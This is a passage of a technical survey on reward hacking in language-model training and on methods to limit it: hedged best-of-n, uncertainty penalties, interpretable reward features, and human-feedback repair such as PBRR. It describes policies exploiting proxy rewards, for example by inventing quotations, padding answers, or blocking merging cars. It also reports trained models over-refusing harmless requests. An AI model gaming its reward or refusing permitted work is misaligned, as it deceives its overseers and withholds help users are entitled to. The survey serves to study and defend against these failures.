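A system can also limit overoptimisation without estimating uncertainty, by favouring high-scoring responses less strongly when it chooses among its samples. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this hedging. Soft best-of-n, a variant of best-of-n sampling, chooses a response at random but gives higher-scoring responses a greater chance, so three responses scoring 3, 2 and 1 might have chances of 67%, 24% and 9%.

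Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average true reward has at most one turning point as best-of-n selection gets stronger. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best setting. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. It calculates how the average true reward changes with the strength of selection and finds the point where it stops rising.

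A small calculation shows how early that point can come. Rank responses by proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that each response's true reward equals its rank, except that the top 5% exploit the reward model and are worth 0. The average true reward of best-of-n is then

n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n + 1)

It peaks at 0.62 with only four samples. With 50 samples it is 0.07, because an exploit nearly always wins.

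In their controlled experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the true reward fall as the proxy rose among the highest-scoring responses. Even when this affected only the top 5%, well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more samples. They then tested small trained proxies against a separate reward model, AlpacaRM, as the gold standard, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where overoptimisation occurred, adjusting the strength of selection avoided the fall in gold reward. In a few cases the proxy was so poor that the best setting was to ignore it.

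This kind of hedging doesn't use a hypothesis space or posterior, so it avoids most of the difficulties of scaling IRD. But it needs true-reward scores for calibration, perhaps from a stronger reward model that is too expensive to use all the time. It also applies the same restraint to good and bad responses. In the calculation above, a method that recognised and rejected the exploits could keep drawing samples and approach a true reward of 0.95, while best-of-n can reach at most 0.62.

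### Whether a KL penalty is enough

The KL penalty also restrains everything the policy does. An uncertainty method is worth using only if it does better than a well-tuned KL penalty.

In the earlier example, with a KL penalty of strength 0.1, one extra point from the reward model raised the share of responses with invented quotations from 1 in 10,000 to 69%. Increasing the strength to 0.22 would keep that share at about 1%. But it would also keep a helpful trait at about 1% if the trait was just as rare and earned the same extra point, because the penalty applies equally to both.

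Suppose the strength stays at 0.1 and we add the Gaussian uncertainty penalty, with its β also set to 0.1. If the reward model's standard deviation is about 0.45 for responses with invented quotations and close to 0 for the rest, the penalty cancels the extra point. The invented quotations then stay at about 1 in 10,000, and the helpful trait can still rise to 69%.

That result depends entirely on the posterior. The uncertainty penalty has no effect if the posterior is narrow for both traits. If it is wide for both, optimisation makes neither more common, and the user misses out on a real improvement, much as a gridworld agent might avoid a pot of gold along with the lava. This second case is a serious risk for any method that treats unfamiliarity as uncertainty, because the best responses are often unusual.

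The experiments favour using both penalties, since the cautious ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested needed a much lighter KL penalty than a single reward model did. Hahami and colleagues' formula offers a reason why the balance matters. A heavy KL penalty makes β large, which brings the result of every scoring rule close to the plain average, so uncertainty estimates can make a difference only when the KL penalty is light. Singha's comparison doesn't help here because its trust-region baseline, which did no better than an ordinary agent, limits the size of each policy update rather than the total distance from a reference policy.

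*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* argues that a pessimistic reward model makes the KL penalty unnecessary. Dropping the penalty would be risky with any of the uncertainty estimates tested so far, because an error shared by the reward models produces no disagreement between them, so the reward estimate isn't lowered. A KL penalty still limits how far the policy can move towards such an error.

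Khalaf and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the KL penalty can also fail when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few responses get enormously inflated scores. Suppose that one response in a billion has a proxy score of 10,000 and no real value. A policy that gives such responses a probability of 1 in 1,000 raises its average proxy reward by 10 points but gains almost no true reward. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.01, so a penalty based on that distance alone does little to discourage the change.

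## Adding back what is missing: readable features and further human feedback

No decision rule can correct an error that the uncertainty estimate misses. If every member of an ensemble overrates padding, or an embedding makes lava look like a mixture of dirt and grass, a cautious agent gets no warning that the reward is wrong. Researchers have tried to supply the missing information in two ways. Some recover readable features from learned rewards, so that a person can see what is being rewarded and object to it. Others ask people further questions that might expose the proxy reward's mistakes.

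### Rebuilding a reward from a few readable features

In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) tested how much of a learned reward a short formula can replace. They wrote several formulas, trained a language model on each with reinforcement learning, and checked every 500 steps whether the score from a 34-billion-parameter gold reward model was still rising.

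| Formula | Gold score during training |
|---|---|
| Length (words ÷ 100) | Rises for 1,000 to 1,500 steps, then falls |
| Length × variety | Eventually falls, but by much less |
| Length × variety × relevance | Rises reliably |
| As above for open-ended prompts; variety × similarity to a reference answer for the rest | Rises most consistently |

Variety is the share of three-word sequences in a response that are unique. A response of n words has n − 2 such sequences, so length times variety is roughly the number of unique sequences divided by 100. Copying a paragraph therefore adds almost nothing to this product, but new material on another subject still raises it. The relevance score, which compares embeddings of the prompt and the response, removes much of the incentive to add off-topic material. Relevance alone failed in much the same way as length alone.

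So a few features were enough for a proxy that kept working for as many as 5,000 training steps. But the gold model had learned from AI judgements, and any bias it had towards long answers would have made the formula look better. The result is also a problem for IRD, because Kim and Seo found that multiplying the features worked better than adding them, so a hypothesis space of weighted sums would have excluded their best reward. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but it changes the reward, because going from 100 words to 200 would then raise the reward as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

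The formula also contains only what Kim and Seo thought of. Nothing in it would register an invented quotation.

Reward models that score named attributes, such as URM by Lou and colleagues, have the same limit. A designer could put a readable prior on the weights that combine the scores. Suppose the weight on verbosity could be anywhere from −1 to 1, and rewards are measured relative to a typical response. Changing verbosity by two points could then lower the reward by up to two points, so a worst-case agent would make that change only if gains on other attributes outweighed the possible loss. However, each attribute score comes from a trained network, and a policy can learn to write text that the helpfulness score overrates. Uncertainty about the weights doesn't account for that error, and an attribute that nobody rated has no weight.

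### Extracting features from a trained reward

Researchers can look for features that training has already produced instead of writing their own list. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this in *IR3* with a three-step method, which starts with a language model trained on an unknown reward and the version of that model from before the training.

1. Reconstruct the reward. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained model and four from the earlier one, and train a new network to pick out the trained model's response.
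2. Split the reward into features. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a long learned dictionary, does this for the new network's final hidden state.
3. Find the features behind known faults. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 responses that people have already identified as exploiting the reward.

The first step uses the earlier result that the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). Dividing this policy by π₀ and taking the logarithm gives r/λ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. All five responses answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels and the network can learn r/λ from the choice among them.

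The second step gives a readable total because the last layer is linear:

r = Σ ωᵢfᵢ + c

where fᵢ is the activity of feature i and ωᵢ is the reward for one unit of it. An earlier method shows why a linear layer is not enough. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, reconstructed the reward behind small models trained to avoid toxic language by fitting a linear layer to a language model's hidden states. They chose a linear reward so that each weight would have a clear meaning, but a dimension of a hidden state usually has no meaning that a person could name.

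In the third step, Beigi and colleagues flag a feature if the reward it adds in the exploiting responses is at least two standard deviations above normal. Suppose restating the question normally adds 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3, but adds 1.1 in those responses. That is three standard deviations above normal, so the method flags it. If relevance normally adds 2.0 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and adds 2.4 in the same responses, the increase is only half a standard deviation, so the method does not flag it.

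The reconstruction was fairly accurate. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and the real reward was between 0.81 and 0.89. The two rewards also agreed on 89% to 93% of the highest-scoring tenth of responses, where exploits are most likely. For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features. GPT-4o described them from the text that activated them most, and they fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding.

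Beigi and colleagues then retrained the models, either removing the flagged features or penalizing them. The table shows the gold score and how far it was from the proxy score in one experiment, and how often the models refused harmless requests in another.

| Training | Gold score | Proxy minus gold | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward only | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
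| Flagged features removed | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Flagged features penalised | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

These are large improvements, and the last model also refused slightly more of the harmful requests than the first. But the comparison favours the feature-based methods, since they used labelled examples of the fault and the KL penalty did not. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that needing such examples limits the method on faults nobody anticipated. IR3 also differs from IRD in that it reconstructs the proxy that shaped the model, as a single reward, and people must identify where that proxy departs from the true reward.

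### The factors in a Bayesian non-negative reward model

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* introduces the Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM), which learns its features and reward together. BNRM describes each response by 1,024 factors. To compute the reward, it multiplies each factor's activity by a weight that is the same for every response, then adds the results. The activities and weights cannot be negative, and the prior pushes many of them towards zero.

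Nobody chooses what the factors mean, so after training, the researchers showed GPT-5 the responses that activated a factor most and asked for a description. Of the heavily weighted factors, number 491 corresponds to step-by-step instructions and number 238 to very short answers. Number 343 is harder to interpret because it is active both when the model refuses a harmless request, such as how to blow up a balloon, and when the model gives instructions for violence or crime. A designer could not choose a sensible prior for the weight of a factor that combines excessive caution with a lack of caution.

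The problem recurs in other training runs. In one, factor 823 belongs to both the safety-refusal group and the unsafe-compliance group. The researchers write that seven groups of factors reappear across runs, models and datasets, but in their table only four of the seven appear in every setting.

BNRM seems to be a better proxy than an ordinary reward model. On comparisons where the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123. Training took only 1.3% longer on an 8-billion-parameter model. But these results don't show whether the posterior over the weights is wide where the scores are wrong.

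The ban on negative weights also conflicts with worst-case planning. If lava had its own factor, its value would be 0 or more in every posterior sample, so even the most cautious agent could not conclude that lava is disastrous.

### Would a feature for lava appear?

IRD's calculation could be applied to recovered features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* suggests letting candidate neural rewards share all but their last layer, and BNRM's 1,024 factors could serve as the output of the shared layers. Neither BNRM nor IR3 tries this. BNRM infers a distribution over its weights, but from people's comparisons rather than from a proxy reward and the behaviour it produced. The closest experiment described so far is the Atari work by Brown and colleagues, which also used rankings, and its features were unnamed.

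Such inference would protect against an unforeseen fault only if one of the features represented that fault, and IR3's autoencoder may well not learn such a feature. It is trained to minimise the error in reconstructing the hidden state, plus a penalty for errors that change the reward. Leaving out a property that doesn't affect the reward, as lava didn't affect the gridworld's proxy reward, adds nothing to that penalty, so the autoencoder is less likely to learn a feature for it. The autoencoder also keeps only the most active features of each response.

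The text used to train the dictionary also matters. In the earlier example, 1 in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses contained an invented quotation, and optimisation raised the share to 69%. A sample of 50,000 reference responses would therefore include about five with invented quotations, while 50,000 responses from the optimised policy would include about 34,500. A dictionary trained on the optimised policy's responses is much more likely to have an entry for invented quotations.

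But the same abundance can defeat IR3's test. Suppose that a feature is either on or off, that it is on in every example of the fault, and that it is also on in a share s of the responses that define what is usual. The examples then lie

√((1 − s)/s)

standard deviations above the average. This exceeds the threshold of two only if s is below 20%. At 69% it is 0.67, so the test would treat the invented quotations as normal. If the reference policy's responses defined what is usual, s would be 0.0001 and the result would be 100.

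A team could go further and rank all the features by how much optimisation had increased them, which needs no labelled faults. A feature for invented quotations would then be near the top even if nobody had thought of them. Somebody would still have to recognise it as a fault, since the list would also include improvements.

### Questions about rewards

People can also supply evidence that the original design process lacked. *Active Inverse Reward Design* replaces the designer's single choice of a proxy with a series of smaller choices, and each choice updates the IRD posterior.

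In its main example, Alice designs a reward for an assistant that books flights. She would pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she forgets to include this because her assistant picks a good daytime flight in training. She is then given a choice between two rewards, one that selects a $6 overnight flight and one that selects an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, and the posterior moves towards a penalty for overnight flights. Ordinary IRD would never have learned how she compares these two flights, because neither is the best one available.

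This is a discrete query, in which the designer picks from a short list of complete rewards. In a feature query, the method fixes most of the weights and the designer sets one or a few others, for example with a slider. Both kinds of query use the same rule to choose the next question, which is to maximise

H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward)

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. Suppose that two candidate rewards are equally probable, and that Alice would choose the first option 88% of the time under one and 12% under the other. Her answer is worth 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. If she would answer at random under both rewards, her answer would be just as unpredictable but worth nothing. The second term therefore keeps the method from wasting questions on noise in her choices.

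The researchers tested 20 questions at a time on simulated users, in the flight task and in a 10-by-10 gridworld. Questions chosen by this rule led to less regret in new environments than random questions or ordinary IRD. The rule's success depends on the hypothesis space, though. When the true reward included interactions between features but the method assumed a weighted sum, the posterior became narrow while regret stayed high. The researchers also state that the method can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, so it would not have solved the lava problem.

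### Environments where the proxy may fail

The designer has to see a map with lava to learn about lava. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) let the robot propose the next environment. The designer writes a reward for a few environments, IRD turns it into a posterior, and the robot searches a large collection for the environment that should reduce its uncertainty most. The designer sees how the current reward behaves there and revises it.

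He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane around other vehicles and obstacles. With simulated designers and with robotics experts, the method found difficult cases and improved the car's behaviour in new environments more quickly. In their formulation, the uncertain weights can be those of a neural network, but the car's reward was a weighted sum of six features.

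Unlike inference alone, the method also lets the designer add a feature during the process, so a designer who sees the car fail can add a consideration that was outside the hypothesis space. But the robot can only propose environments from its collection, and He and Dragan note that the method works best when the collection covers everything the robot will meet.

For a language model, a prompt is the obvious counterpart of an environment. But a familiar prompt can lead to a new kind of response, as the invented quotations showed. A method that proposed prompts would have to predict how a policy optimised for each candidate reward would respond to them.

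### Repairing the proxy with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask about behaviour directly. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the designer's proxy and adds a correction g, which is a neural network:

repaired reward = proxy + g

The method trains a policy on the current reward. People then compare the policy's runs with runs from a reference policy, such as an older system or an imitation of human behaviour. The method fits g to all the comparisons so far and trains the policy again.

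Comparisons alone don't determine how to correct the proxy. Suppose the proxy scores a run by the trained policy at 10 and a reference run at 6, but people prefer the reference run. To predict their choice with 88% probability, the reference run must lead by two points, so g has to change the gap by six. It could subtract six points from the trained policy's run or add six to the reference run. Adding them would reward everything the reference policy did, including its mistakes. PBRR therefore penalises any correction to the preferred run, which favours lowering the other run's score. When the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, PBRR penalises corrections to both runs. These penalties shrink over time, so they don't permanently prevent these corrections.

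Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used four simulated tasks known for reward hacking.

| Task | What goes wrong with the proxy |
|---|---|
| Pandemic restrictions | It omits the political cost of lockdowns, so the policy keeps strict ones when infections are low |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | It puts the cost of treatment first, so the policy sacrifices the patient's health |
| Self-driving cars on a highway | It rewards average speed, so the cars block an on-ramp to keep others from merging |
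| Watering tomatoes in a gridworld | Standing at a sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered, so the policy never waters them all |

The experiments compared PBRR with five other methods. One kept the policy close to the reference without collecting new data, two learned a reward from scratch, and two learned a correction in other ways. After two updates, PBRR did substantially better than all five on every task except the highway, where it matched the best of them. By the end, it had matched or beaten every baseline on all four tasks, and its policies outperformed the reference policies. Each result is an average over only three training runs. Simulated people supplied the comparisons, and the true reward determined how likely they were to prefer each trajectory.

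PBRR has two kinds of theoretical guarantee, but the one about learning speed doesn't apply to these experiments. It assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the method can fall back on the most uncertain pair of policies. The researchers judged finding that pair intractable for neural rewards, so they left the fallback out.

The other guarantee, which covers the version they tested, is that if the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference. This holds because if people had preferred the reference, the repaired reward would have ranked it higher, and training would have produced a different policy. But the proof assumes that judgements are noiseless and that people compare every run either policy could produce, and comparing every run is impossible for text.

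### When the posterior chooses the wrong questions

These methods differ in what they need from a learned reward model.

| Method | Named features | Estimate of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Active IRD, choosing between rewards | No | Posterior |
| Active IRD, setting weights | Yes | Posterior |
| Assisted reward design | Not in principle | Posterior |
| Asking about the most uncertain pairs | No | Posterior or disagreement |
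| PBRR, as tested | No | None |

So the lack of named features rules out only the sliders. The estimate of uncertainty is a more serious obstacle, because if it is wrong, the method will also choose the wrong questions. In the earlier example with a two-number embedding, the variance was 0.05 for dirt and 0.03 for lava. If a person scores a terrain with noise of variance 1, the expected information is ½ log₂(1 + variance), or 0.035 bits for dirt and 0.021 bits for lava. The method would therefore choose a twentieth question about dirt before a first question about lava. With a separate feature for each terrain, a question about lava would be expected to give 0.5 bits and would come first. In Gleave and Irving's language-model experiments, choosing comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random, which suggests that this is a practical problem too.

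Feedback on the optimised policy's own outputs avoids the problem, since optimisation finds the proxy's errors and makes them common enough for people to notice. PBRR's results support this reply but also show that it is incomplete. One baseline, residual reward modelling, also collected feedback on runs from the optimised policy, choosing the pairs about which it was most uncertain. Without PBRR's reference policy, it needed more comparisons than PBRR on every task except the highway, even when it used PBRR's way of fitting the correction.

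A comparison reveals a fault only if one of the two responses has it and the other doesn't. Suppose 99% of the optimised policy's responses contain an invented quotation. If both responses in each pair come from that policy, only about 2% of pairs will have an invented quotation in just one response. If one response comes instead from a reference policy that almost never invents quotations, about 99% of pairs will.

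The reference policy must be free of the fault, but it doesn't have to be good. PBRR still matched or beat the baselines when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network. A random reference would probably not work for a language model, because people would prefer almost any fluent answer to random words, so their choices would give no information about quotations. An earlier version of the same model is a more useful reference.

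People must also be able to notice the fault. PBRR's simulated judges knew the true reward, but real annotators may prefer padded answers or overlook a security vulnerability.

Human checks can also miss rare faults. If 1 in 10,000 of the policy's responses has a dangerous flaw, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. A well-calibrated posterior could direct people to such a response, and this is the strongest remaining reason to want one. An approved policy also needs to be checked again if optimisation continues. On the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

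The main problem with feedback on outputs is that the policy has to make the mistake first. That is acceptable in a simulator, or for text that a reviewer reads before anyone acts on it, but IRD was meant to keep a robot out of lava the first time it encountered any.
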